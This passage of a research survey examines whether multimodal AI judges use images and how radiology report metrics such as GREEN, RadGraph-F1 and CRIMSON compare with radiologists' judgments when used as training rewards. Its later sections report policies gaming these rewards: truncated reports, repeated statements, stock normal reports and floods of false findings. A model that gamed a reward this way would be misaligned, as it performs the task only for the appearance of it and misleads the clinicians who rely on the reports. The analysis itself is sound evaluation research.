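They conclude that the presence of an image affects the judges, but its content hardly does. The 37% figure complicates this a little, because it should be near 50% if content had no effect at all. The judges seem to have moved away from what the image showed, but they were not using it as evidence in any sensible way.

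Agreement with the human annotators barely changed, from 54.4% without an image to 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with a misleading one. About a fifth of the labels changed, but a test like the IRS would have found almost no effect because, like the Visual Reliance Score, it counts only the net change in accuracy.

Labelling idioms is quite different from checking an answer against a picture, and the human annotators agreed only moderately, so many of the labels were probably borderline. The study shows that a judge's scores can change with the image even when the judge isn't using what the image shows, but not that these judges would misuse a relevant image.

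### A blind judge or an easy benchmark?

When removing the image changes few decisions, the judge may not be using the image, or the benchmark may not require it. For example, if one answer in a pair contradicts itself, even a judge that interprets images accurately would choose the other answer with or without the image.

Benchmarks seem to differ in how much they depend on the image. In *BaseReward*, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on different datasets. On Multimodal RewardBench, four models trained only on text preferences scored 68.5 to 71.4%, and three trained on preferences about images scored 65.3 to 69.8%. On the VL-RewardBench questions that test for invented content, the text-trained models scored 57.6 to 62.6%, while the image-trained ones scored 78.4 to 95.5%. The second benchmark probably depends more on the image, but the POVID result is a reason for caution, because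 datasets about invented content may share patterns of wording that a model could learn instead of learning to check the image.

The cleanest way to separate the explanations is to keep the text fixed and change which answer is right. For example, a judge could be given two chest X-rays, one with an effusion on the left and one with an effusion on the right, and asked to choose between "left effusion" and "right effusion" for each. A judge that ignores the image makes the same choice both times and is right exactly once. Its accuracy over all such pairs is 50% whatever shortcuts it has learned, so any accuracy above 50% has to come from the image. A judge that scores 50% could still be using the images but misreading them, and asking it directly about each X-ray would help distinguish this from ignoring them.

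Changing the answers instead of the image is easier but gives weaker evidence. In Park and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose correctly in 69.5% of pairs that differed mainly in their visual facts. This suggests that it used the image, if the altered answers can't be recognised from their wording. Training a text-only model on the same kind of pairs would test whether they can.

The question also matters for their remedy, which used GRPO to train a judge to rank a correct answer above one with a visual error, and that one above an answer with both a visual error and faulty reasoning. Accuracy on the altered pairs rose from 76.6% to 85.7%, but agreement with human preferences on ordinary pairs, excluding ties, rose only from 62.3% to 64.5%. The judge may have learned partly to recognise altered text, or preferences in ordinary pairs may seldom depend on the kind of error it learned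 to find.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) also trains on altered text, without human preferences. It pairs true captions with versions in which, for instance, a colour, number or spatial word is wrong. This training raised the accuracy of a judge built on the open model GLM-4.1V-9B from 56.5% to 69.2% on Multimodal RewardBench, but only from 57.0% to 60.2% on VL-RewardBench. About a quarter of the training pairs use text from another image. In most of these, the wrong caption is the true one followed by text from the other image's caption, and a model might detect where the two join without seeing the image.

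### Newer judges

*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) gives only weak evidence that a newer judge depends much more on images. It tested Qwen3-VL-30B with the right images, images from other questions, or a blank grey square, and without the right images the judge's accuracy was close to chance. But half of the sample came from the image-editing task in Multimodal RewardBench 2, where the answers being compared are themselves images, so replacing them removes the answers as well as the evidence. The other half, from the same benchmark, tests reasoning about images. There the judge was right only 55.1% of the time even with the right images, so it had little accuracy to lose.

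Their remedy takes a similar approach to BIRCH. The judge first describes the images, then lists the claims in each answer and checks them against its descriptions before giving a score. Without any training, this order raised accuracy by 3.8 points on image editing and 1.7 on reasoning. Training also rewarded the judge for reversing its verdict when the two answers swapped places. The trained judge reached 77.0% on the whole benchmark, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could in principle write descriptions that don't depend on the image and still produce consistent verdicts.

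Graders of generated pictures have to use the image, because it is what they score, but they don't necessarily read it well. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that no existing grader trained on human preferences was strong at both predicting those preferences and visual reasoning, which includes counting objects.

Omar and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most recent proprietary judges in these experiments, on idioms. Adding an image changed 9 to 12% of their labels, compared with about 8% when only the instruction changed. They were steadier than most of the other judges, but the right response in that task was to ignore the image, so the result doesn't show whether they would use an image that matters. Testing them on pairs with fixed text and swapped images would be an easy way to find out.

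## How closely do radiology report metrics follow radiologists' judgments?

In radiology, researchers can test a grader against experts, because several groups have asked radiologists to count the errors in draft reports and compared those counts with scores from automatic metrics. Most of these metrics compare only texts, and they can treat a single missing word very differently.

### One missing "no"

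Suppose the reference says "There is no pleural effusion" and the draft says "There is pleural effusion".

BLEU and ROUGE measure word overlap. BLEU-4 counts how many of the draft's words and phrases of up to four words also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. All four words of the draft occur in order in the five-word reference, so the draft gets a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.89 out of 1. "The pleural spaces are clear" would be a correct draft, but it shares only one word with the reference and gets 0.2. BLEU-4 gives low scores to such short sentences, but a draft that copies a 100-word reference and drops only the "no" still gets a BLEU-4 of about 0.97.

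BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on its context, and the metric matches each word with the most similar one in the other text. This helps with synonyms but not much with negation, since a statement and its denial are about the same thing. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) edited reports, for example changing "No evidence of pneumothorax [a collapsed lung]" to "Pneumothorax is present". Reports with serious negation errors still averaged 97.7 out of 100 on BERTScore.

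Other metrics extract labels or entities from the reports and compare those. CheXbert-F1 labels each report for 14 fixed categories, including pleural effusion, so it detects the error but would miss an effusion reported on the wrong side. RadGraph-F1 uses a program that tags each observation as present or absent, so a strict version gives credit for "pleural" but not for "effusion". Versions differ in what they count as a match, according to Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose software package *RadEval* brings together many of these metrics.

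RadCliQ, the composite metric that Gundersen and colleagues used as a reward, weights its components to predict how many errors radiologists find in a report. The missing "no" therefore changes the RadCliQ score only if it changes the score of one of those components.

The newest metrics use a language model to find errors. In this example, GREEN would count one clinically significant error and no matching findings, for a score of 0. RadFact splits both reports into single statements and checks whether each one follows from the other report, and here neither statement does.

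The CRIMSON metric (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) weights abnormal findings by severity: 1 for urgent findings, 0.5 for those that need non-urgent action, 0.25 for minor ones and 0 for expected or harmless ones. It ignores normal findings. If the effusion has a weight of 0.5 and is the only finding, a draft that invents it scores −0.33, while a draft that misses a real one scores 0. A fully correct draft scores 1 in both cases.

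*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) lists the findings in each report, pairs those about the same thing, and grades the differences. It would pair the two effusion statements and record one contradiction, whose urgency would depend on why the doctor ordered the scan. The main score is the number of significant errors, and a radiologist can trace each one to a pair of statements.

A metric can also have an explicit rule for contradictions. *RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forbids any match between two statements that can't both be true. The metric scored a rewording with the same meaning higher than one with the opposite meaning in 597 of 599 cases. However, handling negation correctly is a basic requirement, and it doesn't show that a metric weighs different errors as a radiologist would.

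### Fifty studies and 200 borrowed reports

ReXVal is the usual test of how closely these metrics follow radiologists' judgments. It covers 50 chest X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR, each with its radiologist's report as the reference and four candidate reports, 200 in all. The candidates are real reports about other patients, not model outputs. Each was retrieved because it scored well against the reference on one of four metrics: BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph-F1 or a similarity measure based on CheXbert. Six board-certified radiologists compared each candidate with the reference text and counted its errors in six categories, separating clinically significant errors from insignificant ones. GREEN uses the same six categories, which may give it some advantage on this test.

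Schwartz and colleagues compared metrics on pairs of candidate reports for the same radiograph. A metric ranks a pair correctly if it gives the higher score to the report in which the radiologists found fewer errors. The table leaves out pairs that a metric scored equally, and guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly.

| Metric | False findings | Omissions | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 77.7% | 68.7% | 76.9% |
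| GREEN | 71.4% | 68.5% | 73.9% |
| RadFact | 76.9% | 55.8% | 72.6% |
| RadGraph-F1 | 67.2% | 49.7% | 65.3% |
| CheXbert-F1 | 56.2% | 63.6% | 59.3% |
| BERTScore | 56.0% | 55.3% | 57.5% |
| ROUGE-L | 46.1% | 51.9% | 50.2% |
| BLEU-4 | 42.2% | 49.1% | 45.1% |

The language-model metrics do best, but they still rank about a quarter of the pairs wrongly. ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 do no better than guessing. The order of the top metrics is uncertain because there are only 50 studies. RadRef, Schwartz and colleagues' own metric, uses the X-ray instead of a reference. Its combined figure is 73.1%, with a 95% interval from 61% to 84%.

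Several metrics do worse on omissions than on false findings. RadFact drops by 21 points and RadGraph-F1 by 17, to about chance. If a metric barely distinguishes which of two drafts leaves out more, training a policy on it does little to discourage omissions.

### Why pooling flatters a metric

Many papers pool all 200 candidates instead of comparing only those for the same film. They usually report Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a τ of 0.5 means that the rankings agree on the order of 75% of pairs.

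Pooling reports from different films makes metrics look better because some films are harder to report than others. Suppose two candidate reports for a simple film have 0 and 1 errors, and two for a complicated film have 4 and 5. A metric scores both reports for the simple film above both for the complicated one, but gets the order wrong within each film. It ranks four of the six pairs correctly, or 67%, even though it is wrong on both pairs that compare reports for the same patient.

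In ReXVal, the radiologists' error counts correlate with report length at τ = 0.546. Longer reports contain more statements that can be wrong, and they often describe sicker patients. When Schwartz and colleagues pooled the studies, BLEU-4's agreement rose from 45.1% to 70.7%, and every other reference-based metric gained at least 7 points. Corbière and colleagues found that a candidate report's word count predicts the pooled error counts with a τ of 0.59, compared with 0.63 for GREEN.

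Comparisons within one film matter most for training because GRPO compares several drafts for the same film. A metric's ability to tell an easy film from a hard one doesn't help with this.

### Drafts written by models

A policy in training produces its own drafts, and their errors may differ from those in another patient's report. Xu and colleagues therefore collected 624 drafts from three report-writing models, three for each of 208 studies, and had board-certified radiologists mark the errors. Corbière and colleagues later ran more metrics on these drafts and built a third test set, MetricEval-BodyCT, from CT scans of the chest and abdomen. The table shows pooled values of τ, where a higher value means closer agreement with the radiologists' judgments.

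| | ReXVal, all errors | Xu and colleagues' drafts, significant errors | Body CT, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Number of words | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| One radiologist with another | 0.81 | not given | 0.69 |

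Agreement with radiologists falls sharply outside ReXVal. On the model-written drafts, GREEN, CRIMSON and RadFact do no better than a word count. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, CheXbert-F1 tended to give higher scores to drafts with more significant errors.

The weakness on omissions in ReXVal doesn't carry over either. Within studies, Xu and colleagues found that CheXbert-F1 tracked significant omissions fairly well (τ = 0.50, with the sign reversed so that higher is better), while GREEN tracked them less well (0.25). No metric they tested clearly tracked false findings. It would therefore be unwise to choose a metric for its strength on one type of error in ReXVal, because that strength may not persist on a policy's drafts.

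RadMatch's lead also depends partly on pooling drafts from different studies. On Xu and colleagues' drafts, its advantage over CRIMSON shrinks from 0.27 to 0.10 when only drafts for the same study are compared. A stronger language model probably explains part of the remaining advantage. Corbière and colleagues gave the same model both reports in a single prompt and asked for the number of significant errors. Its answers agreed with radiologists about as well as RadMatch did on ReXVal (0.81 against 0.79) and slightly better on Xu and colleagues' drafts (0.56 against 0.52). RadMatch's separate steps make the errors traceable but don't seem to make the count more accurate.

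### Errors planted in CT reports

MetricEval-BodyCT has 100 reference reports, half on the chest and half on the abdomen and pelvis. A language model rewrote each report three times in a single style and planted up to seven errors in each version. Two of four radiologists then read each version without knowing which errors the model had planted. Length and style barely vary among the versions of a report, so word count is useless as a metric on this set.

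The model was meant to insert only clinically significant errors, but the radiologists logged 1,582 errors and rated just 29% of them as significant. They also disagreed with each other more about significance than about the number of errors (τ = 0.40 for significant errors and 0.69 for all errors).

On significant errors, agreement with the radiologists (τ) was 0.45 for RadMatch, 0.35 for CRIMSON and 0.16 for GREEN. Corbière and colleagues correctly describe RadMatch's result as on par with the agreement between experts, but a metric can match the agreement between two readers and still have plenty of room to improve. If each radiologist's count is the same true quantity plus independent noise, and two radiologists' counts correlate at 0.40, a perfect measure of the true quantity would correlate with each of them at √0.40, or about 0.63. This formula is for ordinary correlations and only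 roughly applies to τ.

Corbière and colleagues also had radiologists review RadMatch's decisions on 60 other studies, most of them with drafts from report-writing models. The radiologists agreed with 93.6% of the errors it counted, but kept only 75 of its 100 "significant" ratings. They could see each decision before judging it, which probably made them more likely to agree.

### Tests that isolate one weakness

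*ReEvalMed*, the source of the negation example, contains 400 pairs of original and edited reports. Half of the edits are clinically serious, such as changing a 3 cm mass to 8 cm, and half are harmless rewordings. A good metric should give much lower scores to the serious edits. GREEN scored the two groups almost the same, averaging 74.3 on the serious edits and 74.8 on the harmless ones. BERTScore gave the serious edits higher scores than the harmless ones (97.3 against 93.0), as did RadGraph-F1 (81.4 against 58.6).

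Part of this comes from how Li and colleagues built the test. They kept most of the surrounding report in pairs with a serious error, but often cut pairs with a harmless edit down to the edited part. A report with nine correct statements and one serious error scores 0.9 on GREEN, while a harmless rewording that stands alone scores 0 if GREEN wrongly counts it as an error. The test therefore shows that scores depend heavily on how much of the text has changed, but it exaggerates how badly metrics would confuse the two kinds of edit in complete reports.

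Baharoon and colleagues tested CRIMSON on RadJudge, a set of 30 pass-fail cases in which three cardiothoracic radiologists had agreed how to rank the candidate reports. CRIMSON passed all 30, GREEN passed 10, and ROUGE-L passed 2. The cases cover ten principles, including sensitivity to the patient's age and giving no credit for normal findings. CRIMSON's design follows these principles, and metrics that don't receive the patient's age cannot pass some of the cases. The result therefore shows that CRIMSON works as its developers intended, but it is weaker evidence that CRIMSON is better in general.

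Their larger test, RadPref, is closer to an independent comparison. It has 100 reference reports with two candidates each, and three cardiothoracic radiologists rated every candidate from 1 to 5. The test measures how closely the difference between a metric's scores for the two candidates follows the difference between their ratings. When Corbière and colleagues repeated the test, CRIMSON and RadMatch both reached a τ of 0.64. They also found that every pair in the released data consists of one report by the model MedGemma and one by a GPT model. A metric could do better on such pairs by scoring one model's style higher, although that would not help it predict how much the ratings differ.

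In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) asked clinical experts to rate the 175 draft CT reports on which eight metrics disagreed most. GREEN followed the ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.53 for RadGraph-F1. BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore had correlations between 0.26 and 0.35. CRG, a metric designed for CT, had a negative correlation.

GREEN's 0.70 here looks hard to reconcile with its 0.16 on MetricEval-BodyCT. The two figures are different statistics, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. A likelier reason is that Sharma and colleagues' drafts came from seven very different models, so some were probably much worse than others, while the CT reports are careful copies of a good report with errors planted in them. Sharma and colleagues also planted errors in reference reports. GREEN fell by only 0.08 after one error but by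 0.61 after many, while BERTScore fell by just 0.02 even after many. Metrics seem to be much more reliable for identifying a bad report than for ranking two fairly good ones, which a policy will produce more often as it improves.

### Reading the drafts against the film

In all of the tests so far, experts judged reports against a reference text. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists judged them against the images instead. The 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma wrote ten reports for each of 97 studies. For each of 12 categories, such as pneumothorax or heart silhouette, the radiologists marked whether the category was relevant and whether the report was correct, incorrect or missing something. A report was admissible if it was correct in every relevant category, and 39.4%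 of the 970 reports were.

The researchers then compared 14 variants of automatic metrics with these judgments. GREEN had the highest rank correlation at 0.70 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.80), followed by RadCliQ at 0.48, BERTScore at 0.47, RadGraph-F1 at 0.37 and BLEU at 0.27. CheXbert-F1 was at −0.13, with an interval that includes zero. One reason may be that it counts a missed pneumothorax and an invented minor bone change as one error each, although only the first is likely to endanger the patient.

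GREEN's result is encouraging, since the metric is computed without the film. But the correlations use averages over the ten reports for each study, so they show only that GREEN scores tend to be higher for films that MedGemma reported well. GRPO would need scores that identify the best of ten reports for one film, and the correlations don't show whether GREEN's do.

The radiologists also judged the original reports by the same standard and found 30 of the 97 inadmissible. That share isn't a reliable estimate of how often the original radiologists misread films. The readers received only the findings section, so they may have counted as missing something that the radiologist had put in the impression, and the 97 studies were the ones they finished in the time available, not a random sample. Radiologists' own reports also drew criticism in a blinded emergency-department study, where 13.9%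 received a serious disagreement rating.

### Three gaps between a score and the truth

A reward based on a reference report can go wrong in three places, and most validation studies measure only one of them.

**Between metric and reader.** This is the gap that ReXVal measures. A better language model can narrow it, as RadMatch's results suggest.

A metric can mark down a draft report for correctly naming a nodule that the reference report omits, and a radiologist who compares only the two texts would do the same. The metric and the radiologist can therefore agree perfectly and both be wrong about the image. Better text comparison would not fix this, and a metric could score 100% on ReXVal while treating every mistake in the references as correct.

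Radiologists' total error counts on ReXVal agree well with one another (τ = 0.81), but that figure is pooled and probably partly reflects report length. Li and colleagues calculated the average correlation between two radiologists separately for each type of error and for each metric used to retrieve the reports. These correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 for significant errors and from −0.06 to 0.32 for insignificant ones. A metric that weights errors by significance therefore has to use someone's threshold, and a policy trained on it will learn that threshold even if radiologists at another hospital would set a different one.

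### Agreement on ordinary reports and pressure from training

Validation sets contain reports that nobody wrote to score well on the metric being tested. In such reports, the features the metric measures tend to go together with quality. For example, a report that shares many findings with the reference usually also describes the film well. A policy rewarded for such a feature can learn to produce it without the quality, and the correlation from the validation set then no longer applies.

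Corbière and colleagues repeated the text of every ReXVal candidate. The repetition adds no information, but it raised GREEN's average score by 0.08, probably because GREEN counted more of the repeated matches than of the repeated errors. GREEN's τ with the radiologists hardly changed, moving from 0.62 to 0.63, because every report was padded in the same way and the ranking stayed nearly the same. The usual validation test therefore did not detect a trick that would raise the reward in training, where a policy can repeat itself in one draft and not in another. RadMatch's error count rose by only 0.02 under the same repetition, so it is more resistant to this trick, though not necessarily to others.

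Validation sets also rarely include reports that state no findings. Schwartz and colleagues compared a report without any findings with drafts by MAIRA-2, a report-writing model, on 150 studies. Counting ties as half a win, the empty report won 90.7% of the comparisons under BERTScore, 54.7% under CRIMSON, 10.7% under GREEN and 1.0% under BLEU-4. CRIMSON had the best agreement with radiologists on ReXVal, and BLEU-4 had the worst.

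CRIMSON's figure may be fair for some of the drafts. CRIMSON gives a normal report a 0 when the patient has abnormal findings that count toward the score, and a draft falls below 0 if its errors outweigh its correct findings. A radiologist might prefer to start from a normal template rather than from such a draft. But for a policy that still makes many mistakes, the quickest way to raise this score may be to report fewer findings, and a high τ on ReXVal doesn't reveal that incentive.

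ReXVal also has only 200 candidates, while a training run like Gundersen and colleagues' produces about 1.2 million drafts. If one draft in a thousand has a flaw that raises its metric score, a set the size of ReXVal would most likely contain no example of it. At that initial rate, the training run would produce about 1,200 such drafts, and each time one outscored the others for the same film, the update would make the flaw more common.

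## What happens when a report metric becomes the training reward?

Before judging a policy trained on a report metric, it helps to know how high a report written without any image can score on that metric.

### The score of a report that ignores the film

In *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction*, Seibold, Jaus and colleagues (2026) measured this on two test sets. They submitted the same normal report for every patient, using the most common of 2,070 findings sections from the MIMIC-CXR training set. As a second baseline, they gave each patient a section drawn at random from the same 2,070. They compared both baselines with report-writing models that were given one frontal X-ray. These included MedGemma and two models specialized for chest X-rays, CheXagent-2 and CheXOne.

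The table shows GREEN and two versions of CheXbert-F1, which compares 14 labels per report. Micro-F1 pools the counts for all labels, so common labels dominate. Macro-F1 averages the 14 separate F1 scores, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

| | GREEN, MIMIC-CXR | GREEN, OpenI | Micro-F1, MIMIC-CXR | Micro-F1, OpenI | Macro-F1, MIMIC-CXR | Macro-F1, OpenI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
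| Most common report | 0.188 | 0.649 | 0.037 | 0.420 | 0.008 | 0.040 |
| Random report | 0.142 | 0.300 | 0.238 | 0.136 | 0.140 | 0.071 |
| MedGemma (4B) | 0.280 | 0.649 | 0.458 | 0.491 | 0.232 | 0.190 |
| CheXagent-2 | 0.310 | 0.407 | 0.580 | 0.399 | 0.386 | 0.277 |
| CheXOne | 0.317 | 0.608 | 0.592 | 0.549 | 0.339 | 0.268 |

OpenI is a public collection of mostly normal chest X-rays. On this dataset, using the same normal report for every patient ties with MedGemma on the GREEN metric and beats both specialist models. No model scored higher from a single frontal film, although the general-purpose model Qwen3.5 reached 0.669 when it received all the images of each study. On MIMIC-CXR, the same normal report scores 0.188, and the best system in the comparison scores 0.320.

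The difference comes mainly from the mix of patients. Suppose that giving every film the same normal report scores 0.9 on normal films and 0.1 on abnormal ones. A model that reads the films scores 0.8 on normal films, because it sometimes raises a false alarm, and 0.27 on abnormal ones. If 10% of films are normal, the fixed report averages 0.18 and the model averages 0.32. If 70% are normal, the fixed report averages 0.66 and the model averages 0.64. With these invented numbers, reading the films raises the average score only if fewer than 63% of the films are normal.

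Even with a better metric, a fixed normal report can score about as well as the best model. Corbière and colleagues used RadMatch to count clinically significant errors in the reports of ten models and in a fixed normal report. On IU-Xray, another name for the OpenI collection, the fixed report had 0.38 errors per patient and the best model had 0.37, a difference well within chance. On MIMIC-CXR, the fixed report had 2.53 errors per patient. Three models did better, with CheXagent-2 the best at 2.08, and the other seven did worse. The MIMIC-CXR references contain 2.9 significant findings on average, compared with 0.65 for IU-Xray, so there is more to gain from examining the image.

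The mix of normal and abnormal films also affects training. On a normal film, a stock normal report will usually be among the highest-scoring drafts, so if most training films are normal, most updates favour it. Updates on abnormal films discourage the stock report only if the policy sometimes samples a draft that names the abnormality.

### What label F1 reveals, and what it misses

Macro-F1 exposes the normal report immediately. On OpenI, it gives the report 0.040 and MedGemma 0.190, although GREEN gives both 0.649.

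Micro-F1 is less reliable for this purpose because one of the 14 labels is "No Finding". A normal report earns credit for that label on every normal film, which is probably why it scores 0.420 on OpenI, higher than CheXagent-2. On macro-F1, however, a policy that never names an abnormality can't score above 1/14 (0.071), even if it gets "No Finding" right every time.

But macro-F1 can also reward guessing. In both datasets, a random report, which usually describes another patient's film, scores higher on this measure than the normal report because it names some abnormalities and a few happen to be right. A policy rewarded for label F1 could therefore gain by naming more findings, while one rewarded for GREEN could gain by naming fewer.

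Seibold and colleagues' own system, CheXTR, helps show what GREEN responds to because it predicts a list of findings and then uses a separate component to turn the list into text. The researchers could therefore change the text and keep the findings fixed. On MIMIC-CXR, a simple template that stated only the predicted findings scored 0.144 on GREEN. The researchers then chose six commonly denied findings and, whenever one wasn't on the list, added a fixed sentence saying it was absent. GREEN rose to 0.274, while micro-F1 barely changed, from 0.598 to 0.596. The added sentences stated only what the list already implied, though doctors do want to know that a pneumothorax is absent.

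Adding negative sentences doesn't always raise the score. When Corbière and colleagues added five generic normal statements to each candidate report in ReXVal, GREEN fell by 0.06. The candidates were already complete reports, and some of the added statements probably contradicted them or the references.

Even the wording of a normal report can change its score. CheXTR predicted no findings for 1,389 OpenI studies, and each of its two text-writing components produced its own standard normal report. The labels were identical, but one report scored 0.098 higher than the other on GREEN and 0.077 lower on RadGraph-F1. A policy could therefore raise its score on either metric by changing its stock wording, without changing what it says about any patient.

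### Very short reports under RadGraph-F1

Gundersen and colleagues show how much the choice of metric affects training. They ran GRPO from the same starting model, RadVLM, with four different rewards: RadGraph-F1, RadCliQ, BERTScore and GLEU, a measure of shared word sequences.

| Reward | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | RadGraph-F1 | GREEN | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.490 | 0.305 | 0.190 | 0.291 | 207 |
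| RadGraph-F1 | 0.341 | 0.184 | 0.201 | 0.235 | 93 |
| RadCliQ | 0.570 | 0.334 | 0.258 | 0.327 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 0.565 | 0.351 | 0.239 | 0.331 | 206 |
| GLEU | 0.560 | 0.351 | 0.253 | 0.337 | 209 |

With RadGraph-F1 as the reward, the RadGraph-F1 score improved slightly, but reports shrank to less than half their original length and every other metric in the table got worse. The researchers noticed the problem because they also measured length and several other metrics.

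The other three rewards raised RadGraph-F1 more than the RadGraph-F1 reward did. This may be partly because training used a stricter version of the metric than the evaluation did. The stricter version credits an entity only when its relations to other entities also match, so each added detail risks a mismatch. A few stock phrases that many references share are then safer than a detailed description. This explanation is a guess, and confirming it would require the scores on the stricter version.

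The result also makes it harder to justify choosing a reward by how well it agrees with radiologists. On ReXVal, RadGraph-F1 tracks radiologists' error counts better than word-overlap metrics do. Yet training on GLEU, a word-overlap metric, produced much better reports by every measure here. GLEU computes the share of the draft's word sequences that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's word sequences that appear in the draft, then takes the lower of the two. A policy can't raise its score by deleting most of the report, because the second share would fall.

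### Repetition under GREEN

According to Corbière and colleagues, a project called CheXalign used GREEN to decide which of two reports a model should prefer. After training, the model's reports were up to 2.5 times longer, mostly because they repeated statements.

Under this formula, repetition can raise the score. A draft with three matched findings and two significant errors scores 3/(3 + 2), or 0.60. If the draft repeats everything and the comparing model counts the matches twice but the errors once, the score becomes 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75. If the model also counted the errors twice, the score would stay at 0.60. The repetition is easy to notice in the text but can't be detected from the score alone.

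Gundersen and colleagues cite this weakness in their own results, suggesting that GREEN may be slightly higher under BERTScore and GLEU than under RadCliQ because the reports are longer. Length could explain the gap of 0.004 to 0.010 between the rewards. But the starting model's reports were already as long as those from the BERTScore and GLEU runs and scored about 0.04 lower, so length can't explain most of the improvement over that model.

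### A normal report for everybody

Zhang and colleagues ran into the normal-report problem when they applied GRPO directly to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general model without specialized radiology training. Their reward was the sum of RadGraph-F1, micro-F1 on the 14 labels, and RaTEScore, which matches medical terms by meaning. The policy often wrote a generic statement that there were no findings, and its reward soon stopped rising.

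| Training on MIMIC-CXR | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | RadGraph-F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.514 | 0.334 | 0.294 | 0.358 |
| GRPO only | 0.138 | 0.097 | 0.091 | 0.268 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 0.478 | 0.304 | 0.296 | 0.350 |
| Supervised, then GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.547 | 0.348 | 0.296 | 0.363 |
| The same, with edited drafts (EditGRPO) | 0.559 | 0.367 | 0.284 | 0.383 |

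The GRPO-only policy's collapse is obvious from the labels but barely shows in its GREEN score. The policy scores 0.268 on GREEN, higher than MedGemma's 0.225 in the same comparison, even though MedGemma has a micro-F1 of 0.474.

Writing the generic report wasn't the best policy even for this reward. The three averages add up to about 0.64 for the GRPO-only policy and about 1.35 for the supervised model. The GRPO-only policy didn't improve because it rarely sampled anything better, and GRPO can only reinforce what the policy samples. A different reward would not necessarily have helped, since this one already included label F1, the measure that reveals when a policy defaults to normal reports.

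Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme case of the same difficulty in *OraPO*. They also started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. During the first 50 steps, every draft earned zero in about 30% of groups, so GRPO could learn nothing from those groups.

Collapse isn't inevitable, though. Gundersen and colleagues also applied GRPO directly to a general model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, using RadCliQ as the reward. Micro-F1 rose from 0.353 to 0.474 and RadGraph-F1 from 0.108 to 0.225. Macro-F1 rose only from 0.204 to 0.223, so the policy probably learned report style and common findings more than rare findings. The two studies differ in model, reward, inputs and scale of training, and it isn't clear which difference prevented the collapse.

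### Naming almost everything

Chen and colleagues designed their reward to discourage omissions, and it produced reports with many false findings. GPT-4.1 extracts the individual claims from a draft, and a language model checks which of the 14 labels they support. The reward compares these with the correct labels using

F_β = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R),

where P is precision, the share of the draft's positive labels that are correct, and R is recall, the share of the correct labels that the draft includes. A β above 1 gives recall more weight.

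Suppose a film has two abnormalities. A cautious draft names one of them and nothing else, so P is 1 and R is 0.5. A second draft names both but adds four that aren't there, so P is 0.33 and R is 1. The cautious draft scores higher with β = 1 (0.67 to 0.50), but the second scores higher with β = 2 (0.71 to 0.56), despite its four false findings.

The trained policy resembles the second draft. On the CheXpert Plus dataset, its macro-averaged recall was 0.832 and its precision was 0.237. MambaXray-L, the best earlier system in the comparison, had a recall of 0.319 and a precision of 0.377. Their F1 scores were almost the same, at 0.341 and 0.335 respectively. On MIMIC-CXR, the trained policy had a recall of 0.891 and a precision of 0.242.

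Chen and colleagues call this a deliberate trade-off. They argue that a missed finding can delay treatment, whereas a false one usually leads only to further review, and that radiologists check the drafts anyway. The policy therefore did what its designers wanted, so its behavior is not reward hacking.

On MIMIC-CXR, the new policy has a pooled precision of 0.342 and a recall of 0.811, compared with 0.561 and 0.460 for MambaXray-L. For every 200 correct labels, the new policy would find about 162 and add 312 false ones, while MambaXray-L would find 92 and add 72. Each extra correct label therefore comes with about 3.4 extra false ones. That trade would be worthwhile only if a missed finding did more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a false one. The new policy would also give the radiologist many more statements to check and delete.

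The training data may have contributed. The researchers chose 1,000 studies with balanced labels, so rare findings were more common in training than in ordinary practice, and claiming them was rewarded more often.

### Combining metrics

A combined reward can reduce the gain from an exploit, because a trick that raises one metric may lower another. RadGraph-F1 is part of RadCliQ, yet the policy trained on RadCliQ didn't write the very short reports that the policy trained on RadGraph-F1 alone did. The RadCliQ policy's reports became somewhat shorter, and their label F1 and GREEN scores both rose.

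Zhang and colleagues tested more directly the effect of adding a label score. After a supervised stage, they trained on IU-Xray with several combinations of rewards. When the reward was RadGraph-F1 plus RaTEScore, macro-F1 fell from 5.3% to 3.6%. Adding micro-F1 on the labels raised macro-F1 to 6.1% and lowered the other metrics only slightly. A further term that rewarded rare findings more heavily reduced macro-F1 to 5.5%.

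They conclude that the combined reward is effective, but all of these figures are below 7.1%, the most a policy could get without naming a single abnormality. In another comparison on IU-Xray, their full method reached a micro-F1 of 0.512 on the 14 labels, but 0.084 when they counted only five diseases. The policy may therefore still have been writing normal reports for almost everyone. Their version of IU-Xray has only 2,365 training studies, and few show any one disease, so we can infer little from this result about combined rewards on more varied data.

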